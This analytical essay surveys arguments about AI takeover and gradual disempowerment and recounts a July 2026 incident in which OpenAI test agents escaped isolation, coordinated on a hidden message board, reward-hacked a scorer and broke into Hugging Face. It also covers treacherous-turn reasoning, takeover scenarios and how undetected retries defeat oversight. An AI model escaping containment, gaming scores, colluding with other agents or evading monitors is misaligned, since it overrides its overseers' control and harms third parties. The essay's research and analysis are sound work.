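People would plausibly lose bargaining power if nobody needed their work. It is much less clear why the people who own and govern the AI systems would also lose control if those systems did what they asked and warned them truthfully. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the loss of all human power under solved alignment at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate is a personal guess, but it rightly treats the owners' loss of control as the part that most needs explaining. Kulveit and colleagues offer competition and institutional drift as explanations, but neither shows in detail why a small group with so much to lose could not agree to stop.

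This gap in the argument is of limited comfort to most people. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control of the AI systems, humanity as a whole would keep its influence, but almost everyone alive might still lose theirs.

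## How a sudden takeover is supposed to happen

In the slow account, it is hard to explain why the owners of AI systems would lose control of them. In the takeover account, misalignment is a simple explanation, but it is harder to explain how misaligned systems could defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

The usual argument has five premises:

1. Developers build AI agents that plan well and outperform people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and hacking.
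2. Some of these agents are misaligned.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned agent has a reason to seek it.
4. An agent that expects people to correct it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.
5. AI systems that do AI research could improve so quickly that people have little time to respond.

Together, these premises explain why an agent might attempt a takeover and why people might be unprepared. They don't guarantee that the attempt would succeed, and much of the current dispute is about whether it would.

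### Why an agent might seek power and hide it

A misaligned agent has a reason to seek power only if its goal reaches well into the future. An agent that only has to finish today's task gains little from power that takes months to acquire.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains that this would be worse than an ordinary industrial accident because a capable agent with conflicting goals would resist the people trying to fix the problem. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup.

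Whether such an agent should act or wait depends on its chances. Suppose it values control at 100, permanent obedience at 40, and getting caught or retrained at 0. An attempt beats obedience only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of success. Even with a 45 percent chance now, the agent might wait if it expected a 90 percent chance in a year. Waiting is the better choice if the agent has more than a 50 percent chance of getting through the year without anyone retraining or replacing it.

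An agent that expected to be replaced soon might therefore try early and fail, which would warn people. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects that if AI progresses gradually, people will notice such problems well before they become catastrophic. Carlsmith is less hopeful, because an agent that understands why power is useful probably also understands what happens if it gets caught, so there may be few clumsy attempts or none. Training can also hide the problem, because a model that loses points for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect.

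### Bostrom's version, and Yudkowsky and Soares's

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* rests on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that almost all of those goals would give an AI system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom also gave physical reasons to expect machines far beyond human ability. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull.

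Bostrom thought an AI system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours, leaving its rivals no time to catch up. Its earlier behaviour might give no warning, because it could cooperate while it was weak and strike once it was strong enough, which Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*. He imagined a period in which driverless vehicles and other AI systems have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people wrongly conclude that smarter AI is always safer.

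Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, are far more certain of disaster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes yet produced people who use contraception. In their view, a superintelligent system would likewise end up with goals only loosely related to its training, and hardly any such goals would be best served by keeping humans alive.

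Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligent system to learn from it. Methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time they were used on a stronger one.

The analogy with evolution makes it plausible that training leaves AI systems with unintended goals. It gives weaker support to the claim that those goals would almost certainly be fatal, because developers can test a model, look for unwanted goals and train it again, and evolution has no equivalent of these steps. Carlsmith makes a similar point about how much of the training process people control, though he too finds the comparison sobering.

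### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's version concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power. It doesn't rely on a single superintelligence or an extremely rapid jump in ability. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

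| Premise | Probability | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
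| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. With low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He also admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

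The estimate covers power-seeking at any speed, by one AI system or many, so it is not the probability of a *sudden* takeover. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks that events since 2021 have confirmed the first two rows, but accepts the original figures for the rest, should put the risk at about 10 percent. The main remaining uncertainties are whether developers can prevent unwanted power-seeking and whether people could contain it.

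Containment is a serious possibility because seeking power is much easier than getting it. An AI system could try to earn or steal money, run copies of itself on other people's computers, and pay, deceive or threaten people into helping. But laboratories and factories are hard to hide, and training a better model takes enormous computing power. An AI system that outperforms the best individual may still not outperform the best organisation, especially one with its own AI systems. A frightening failure might lead governments to agree to bans that had seemed impossible. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Damage on that scale would be terrible but would leave people in charge.

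### What AI systems can do to a computer network

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from hacking tests. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended.

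In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. The network has stronger security controls, and the institute planted no route for attackers. It had also gone through a security design review, according to the abstract of the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

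Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The 12 successes are a strong result, but they are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In an earlier report, the AI Security Institute explains that its test networks did not penalise models for setting off alerts. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could take over a well-defended company unnoticed. But it shows a large gain in ability in eight months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now,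 according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found more uneven progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent. Its evasion score was almost the same, at 52 percent compared with 51. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

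OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

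Losing the internet would be a disaster, but it would not by itself give an AI system control of humanity. Its computers would still need electricity and repairs, which for now depend on people who could refuse to provide them. The system would have to pay, deceive or coerce those people, or replace them with machines.

### Whether unreliable agents could carry out a takeover

A model that can break into a network might still fail too often to complete a longer plan. The philosopher Gus Skorburg argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) that this unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now. In one of several routes he considers, an AI system runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. In another, it behaves well until robots can replace human supply chains. Every route requires AI systems that are reliable as well as capable.

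Test scores can hide the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. A model that succeeds in 80 percent of attempts has a 99.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41 percent chance of succeeding in all four. Skorburg cites a test on real tax work in which the best models were right 78 percent of the time on a single attempt, but got all five of five attempts right only 29 percent of the time. On a set of realistic office projects, the leading model met every requirement in just 3 percent of tasks.

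His main source is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Its reliability score combines whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with faults and changes of wording, and whether its confidence matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

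Low consistency is not the same as inability, however. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and so does one that fails in four out of five. Only an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A low score therefore means that the agent can sometimes do the task, and an agent that can sometimes do a task may only need another try.

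Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If a single failure ends the plan, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. If the agent can try each step three times and nobody notices the failures, it succeeds about 99.7 percent of the time. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that failures are independent and that people stop the whole plan as soon as they notice one.

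| Chance that people notice each failed try | Plan with 20 steps succeeds | Plan with 200 steps succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.7% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 34% |
| 50% | 59% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 36% | Under 0.01% |

The dispute depends on whether people detect failed attempts and stop them. Over 200 steps, people who notice only one failure in ten, and act on it, would defeat the plan about two times out of three. If they dismiss a failed break-in as an ordinary software fault, the agent can try again.

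Skorburg's tax figures show why unreliability alone offers limited protection. A model that makes random errors and is right 78 percent of the time will be right five times in a row about 29 percent of the time, which is the figure he gives. Random errors are ruinous in accounting, where every answer has to be right, but they matter much less to an attacker who can keep trying without being detected.

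Retries help only if the agent detects that a step has failed, and they don't help when a blind spot makes every attempt fail in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues found that models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not clearly improved on the general assistant tasks, and had worsened in some of the newest models. However, when they introduced technical faults at a rate of 20 percent, most models coped well.

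None of this directly measures the ability to carry out a hostile plan. Rabanser and colleagues used ordinary tasks and tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but neither of the Astra models. Zero Energy had no defenders to notice a mistake. Irregular's evasion score may be the most relevant figure, and it suggests the newest models are much better at breaking in than at staying hidden.

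Skorburg doesn't expect the protection to last, and even modest improvements in reliability would weaken it. An agent that got each step right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 200 steps without a mistake in 82 percent of attempts, leaving defenders no errors to notice.

### Whether a truly general AI would question its goal

Under the objection from reliability, an AI system could still have a dangerous goal. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) reject that assumption. They argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself because it combines an all-powerful general intelligence with mindless, literal obedience to commands. In their view, a truly general intelligence would notice that a command had become absurd and question it.

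Archer and Suhendra contrast this with a chess engine, which never considers whether winning is worthwhile because its goal and legal moves are fixed in advance. They think today's language models are also closed in this way. A model continues the "plot" that its instructions began and cannot recognise that the plot has stopped making sense. On this view, incidents that look like AI going rogue show the limits of its intelligence.

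The usual reply is that understanding what people want does not mean caring about it. A fraudster may understand his victim's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge to rob her. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, and learning what people mean by "good" would not make it start trying to win.

An intelligent agent might well question its plans, as Archer and Suhendra expect, but it would need a standard to judge them by. In the takeover account, that standard is the unwanted goal it learned in training. The agent would drop a plan that didn't serve this goal, and might keep one that did even if people found it monstrous.

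Archer and Suhendra have a good case against the older image of a machine that destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally. Carlsmith, like Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a takeover that doesn't require such a machine, because they worry about goals that nobody chose. Defining general intelligence to include responsible reflection doesn't remove the danger either, because the Astra models took over Zero Energy whether or not they are general in that sense.

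Intelligent systems might still usually care about human values in practice. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated even if every combination is possible in principle, a point he credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Training models on human writing might make such a correlation more likely. Settling the question requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

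### Whether progress could be too fast for people to respond

AI systems that do AI research could make a takeover harder to prevent by leaving less time to respond. If they made progress ten times as fast as today, a year's worth would take about five weeks. While a parliament spent a year on a law, AI would make what is now ten years of progress.

The work that AI cannot speed up would limit this acceleration. Suppose AI did 80 percent of the research ten times as fast, while the other 20 percent, such as waiting for long experiments, took as long as before. Research as a whole would be only about 3.6 times as fast, and at most five times as fast even with infinitely fast AI researchers. Carlsmith calls the plausibility of a very rapid escalation "a very open question".

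Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a fast takeoff in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products and adoption depend on organisations, which change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

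Learning from the real world is also slow when mistakes are dangerous. The AI system AlphaZero took only hours to become better at chess than any human, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because their developers could not let them crash millions of times. Good results in testing can also mislead. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. This was partly because its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

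AI methods have improved a lot in 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The score doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they argue that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. The solutions to open problems are harder to dismiss because they are real work. However, mathematicians and computers can check proofs without putting anyone at risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for rapid progress in such fields.

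The argument that slow adoption limits the danger from AI is weaker for hacking. An AI system can practise on simulated networks as AlphaZero practised chess, and it can often tell immediately whether an attack has worked. Hospitals and banks may take decades to adopt AI, but an attacker doesn't need their permission to enter their networks, so slow adoption offers little protection against the part of a takeover that happens on computers.

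Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could control automated factories, weapons and power grids much more easily than ones that need human workers. As long as people operate most of these, even a system that had broken into every network would need their cooperation. How long that obstacle lasts depends on how quickly companies and governments automate the work.

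## What caused the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The causes include a poor proxy, missing safeguards and a hidden dependency, all of which are part of the slow, incentive-driven account of AI risk, although people who fear a sudden takeover have also cited the incident as a warning.

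### What outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

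Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack. But 533 agents were using the message board while the attack was accelerating, and over 90 percent of them joined in. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, though they say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the team doesn't believe the model deceived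 them but has no way to confirm this.

They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) finds that later episode even more concerning. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how people understand them.

### Tasks that no model had solved

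The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each task requires an agent to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the incentive to cheat as a main cause. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

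Some of that difference probably arises because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that can't solve it keep searching and have longer to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when given more time to reason, and it had given some of them far more reasoning time than its products allow.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, so this was reward hacking, though an unusual form of it. They soon worked out how to produce the correct codes without doing the tasks, but most kept going because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or records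 of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. Attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. The agents were pursuing a proxy they had misunderstood, which makes their behaviour harder to predict from the scoring rules alone.

The habit of pursuing a high score by any means probably came from training, since taking a test does not normally change a model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When the company reviewed that training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by getting around obstacles it should have respected. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself control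 of the computer, changed the time and received the reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run.

### Safeguards left off

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards from its public products. It deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. This is reasonable when a company is testing for dangerous abilities, provided the test environment is secure.

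The lack of monitoring is harder to defend. OpenAI already had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal programming work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the July version might have caught less.

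OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could cut that tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI's technical report describes these experiments as preliminary.

Cutting the tendency 100-fold would not necessarily make an attack 100 times less likely. If the cut had applied evenly in July, about 7 agents would have joined instead of 700. A few agents made the main discoveries and hundreds of others copied them, so 7 might have been enough to cause serious damage. But so few might never have found one another.

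### A shared service

The tests were supposed to keep agents separate, but the agents all got software from the same internal service and found they could use it to leave messages. OpenAI knew about the service and had tested the environment, but it had missed that every agent's isolation depended on this service not carrying messages between agents.

In early July, heavy use by the agents caused the service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but agents had set up a new message board by 8 July. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, and rebuilding the service did not remove the model's tendency to look for other agents.

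Some agents acted differently because of contact with other agents. One agent hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. No agent had the authority to give permission. However, OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate, and it found that they did not reliably question goals that other agents passed to them.

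### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
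| 5 July | Staff investigating the failed service found that someone had gained control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in on 20 July |

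Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign and the alert that ended the tests. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the July failure did not know it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

Better detection alone would not have solved this problem, because people had detected the behaviour and treated it as a series of technical faults. The July repair fits well with Christiano's worry that quick repairs can hide a larger danger, because the tests restarted once the service worked again.

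### Agents that objected

The agents' written reasoning shows that many understood they were breaking the rules. One noted that attacking an outside system went beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Other agents refused. One read about the attack on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to help. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none tried.

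Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. These three behaviours help test the competing explanations of the incident.

### OpenAI's "warning shot"

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. This explanation accounts for why the missing protections mattered so much, and the 100-fold result supports it. It is also the one most favorable to OpenAI's products, because the company is blaming conditions that customers never encounter.

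OpenAI is less convincing when it adds that this was an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. Agents had already built a message board and reached the internet during training in May. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to gain control of some of OpenAI's own systems. The combination may be rare across all of OpenAI's work, but in these conditions it evidently recurred within weeks.

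Safeguards also don't explain the agents' motives. Cotra told Axios that focusing on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives would keep looking for weaknesses.

### The denial that the agents were rogue

Archer and Suhendra do not accept the incident as evidence of rogue AI, which fits their view that a language model can only continue a plot that its instructions have begun. Their theory explains well why some agents noticed they were out of bounds and carried on, since the message board was full of plans for a joint attack and taking part was the obvious next step in the story. It also explains well why one agent accepted "GO" as permission.

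The refusals are a problem for the theory. An agent that reads those plans and refuses to take part seems to be questioning the plot, which Archer and Suhendra say a model cannot do. They could reply that the agent is continuing a different plot, one it learned from safety training. But then the theory would fit both joining and refusing, so it could not predict which an agent will do.

Other sceptics focus more on the test itself. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent did what it was asked to do, by cheating. He was speaking on 22 July, five weeks before the detailed findings came out. The instructions, it turned out, told agents to use only the intended flaw. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) blames OpenAI for failing to restrict its agents properly and journalists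 for repeating the industry's claims about the agents' power. Poor restrictions explain how the agents could get out, but not why so many continued after writing that they shouldn't.

### Incentives without hostility

Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that the incident could have happened without hostile intentions, just through agents responding to rewards that differed from what their designers wanted. He sees the same problem in the companies. They may sincerely want safe AI, but markets and rivalry between countries reward them for building more capable and independent agents.

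This explains why unsolved tasks dominated the message board, and why OpenAI was training a model to persist for so long. Fortunato is probably also right that the agents weren't hostile, since almost all the recorded motives concerned the test. But agents still intended the break-in in the sense that matters for the takeover account, because they chose it as a step towards a passing score, often knowing that it was out of bounds.

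The reward for passing less easily explains why some agents sacrificed their own scores. Training in cooperation could explain this, but that would be a habit from earlier rewards, not a response to the test's incentives. Incentives also don't explain why some agents refused to take part when others with the same instructions and scorer did.

### Halfway to a takeover

Cotra's personal view is much more alarming. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was impressed by the number of agents, how well they cooperated, and how much effort they put into deceiving the scorer.

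In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents first establish a hidden, lasting presence on an AI company's computers. They then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents come to control how it develops future AI. By then governments and armies may also depend on that AI, which would let the agents seize power by force. In late August, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

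Cotra's reading explains the cooperation and the sacrifices better than one that considers each agent separately. The agents' use of leftover material on 19 July also shows that a group's progress can outlast the group. But "halfway" is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the other half is. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to govern anything, and they made little effort to hide from people. When many of them, including the main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July, the attack lost most of its momentum. Cotra accepts that they were not pursuing a long-term plan, though she thinks they could easily have tried harder to deceive people if that had been their aim.

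The refusals are some evidence against her view, because a conspiracy is less reliable when its members sometimes object. They would be more reassuring if any of the agents that refused had told a human. Besides determined agents, her later steps require a company, and then governments, to hand over so much work to AI systems that controlling the systems would amount to controlling the institutions.

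## Whether slow change and sudden takeover are separate dangers

Cotra argues that a takeover would depend on people having already handed much of their work to AI. If so, the two dangers work differently but are not independent, because years of slow change could make a sudden takeover possible.

### Christiano's two stories

Christiano connected the two dangers in 2019. The slow half of *What failure looks like* starts by distinguishing goals people can measure quickly from goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to improve persuasion faster than advice.

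Christiano, who called this scenario "going out with a whimper", expected the same in institutions. Police forces would get better at reducing complaints and reported crime, eventually by hiding their failures and pressuring people who complain. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was affecting the world. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better proxies. As the systems grew more complex, choosing proxies would also become too hard, and people would leave that to trial and error as well. A country that tried to slow this process would fall behind economically and militarily.

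The sudden half, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because people give more work to systems that perform well. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is much more specific, which suggests that they could be common. But developers change models gradually, so a model might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seeking systems exist, testing them for good behaviour may mostly teach them to appear well behaved.

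These systems would do useful work for years, then stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thought this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, which would make conditions stranger for the rest, and frightened people would make mistakes too. It could also happen without visible destruction, if military leaders one day gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

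Slow change makes sudden takeover possible mainly by putting AI into so many essential jobs that people can't manage without it. Before that point, an influence-seeking system that stopped cooperating would lose its position. Slow change also makes the danger harder to see, because proxies fail so often that an early case of influence-seeking could be mistaken for another badly chosen target. People would need AI to monitor AI, and the monitors might seek influence too.

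Neither danger requires the other. A society could drift towards measurable targets for decades without any influence-seeking systems. Christiano also allowed for a takeover with little drift beforehand. He wrote that if AI progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory before the rest of the world had come to rely on AI.

### Handing over infrastructure

An AI system that had broken into every computer network would still need people to run power stations and factories. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will give up this advantage voluntarily, because companies connect the best available model to anything it can improve. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity would be among the best available, so it would probably already be running much of the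 economy.

Caution costs money, which the essay illustrates with two hypothetical investment firms that have equally good AI. One studies every trade its AI recommends, while the other follows the recommendations blindly and makes hundreds more trades a day. If the AI is better than human traders, the careless firm earns far more.

Going back also gets harder with each improvement. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, and 200 once it adopts AI. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard that everyone recently accepted, but it would now mean 100 avoidable deaths a week. The essay concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a realistic plan. It gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives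 at risk, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

The essay accepts that a tribute is a much weaker reason for a shutdown than an emergency, but argues that people would first have to agree there was an emergency, and that opponents would appear as soon as the proposed shutdown had a downside. This is a strong argument against relying on a shutdown of all AI, but a weaker one against replacing a single dangerous model. The essay itself mentions that AI has made switching between software systems cheaper, so the hospital might change models in a week without returning to paper, if the new model didn't share the old one's flaw.

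Governments have also shown that they can withdraw a leading model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models already released. Suspending access to a model that ran power grids would be much harder.

The essay explains how a misaligned AI system could get access to infrastructure without meeting resistance, but it deliberately leaves out how a system would come to have harmful goals. An aligned system with the same access would have no reason to exploit it.

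### Catastrophe without an AI takeover

Slow pressure could also end in a sudden disaster that people start. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, from July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers several ways AI could go very badly within a decade or so, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, a few people seizing power, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand. If things do go badly, he thinks the most likely explanation is a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single one is decisive. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

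In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and each country grows more afraid of the other. Eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

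This scenario builds up slowly and ends suddenly, but no AI system takes control. It resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative account more than Christiano's, and it could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Barak considers a takeover by scheming AI less likely, though he doesn't rule it out. Current models misbehave in ways related to their task. A model may cheat to finish a job, for instance, but it doesn't pretend to do the job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment" and argues that it lets developers use AI to monitor AI, because two models with different instructions won't collude. The Hugging Face incident supports his view of models' goals, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. It also raises some doubt about his view of collusion, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately joined forces.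 However, none of them had been told to monitor the others, so the incident didn't test his claim about monitors.

Barak also suggests how a gradual process could determine whether a takeover ever becomes possible. As AI systems help build their successors, he expects misalignment to either grow or shrink, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly level. If each generation were 10 percent more misaligned than the last, the tenth successor would be 2.6 times as misaligned as the original. If each were 10 percent less misaligned, the tenth would be about a third as misaligned as the original. He is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink with enough investment, even without new discoveries.

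### How slow pressure can end in a jump

A simple equation shows how gradual pressure can produce an abrupt change:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is society's ability to correct its AI systems, on a scale where 1 is good and −1 is poor. The left side is that ability's rate of change over time, *t*. The number *a* stands for outside pressure. Funding for inspectors and for staff who can work without AI raises *a*, and competition to cut those costs lowers it.

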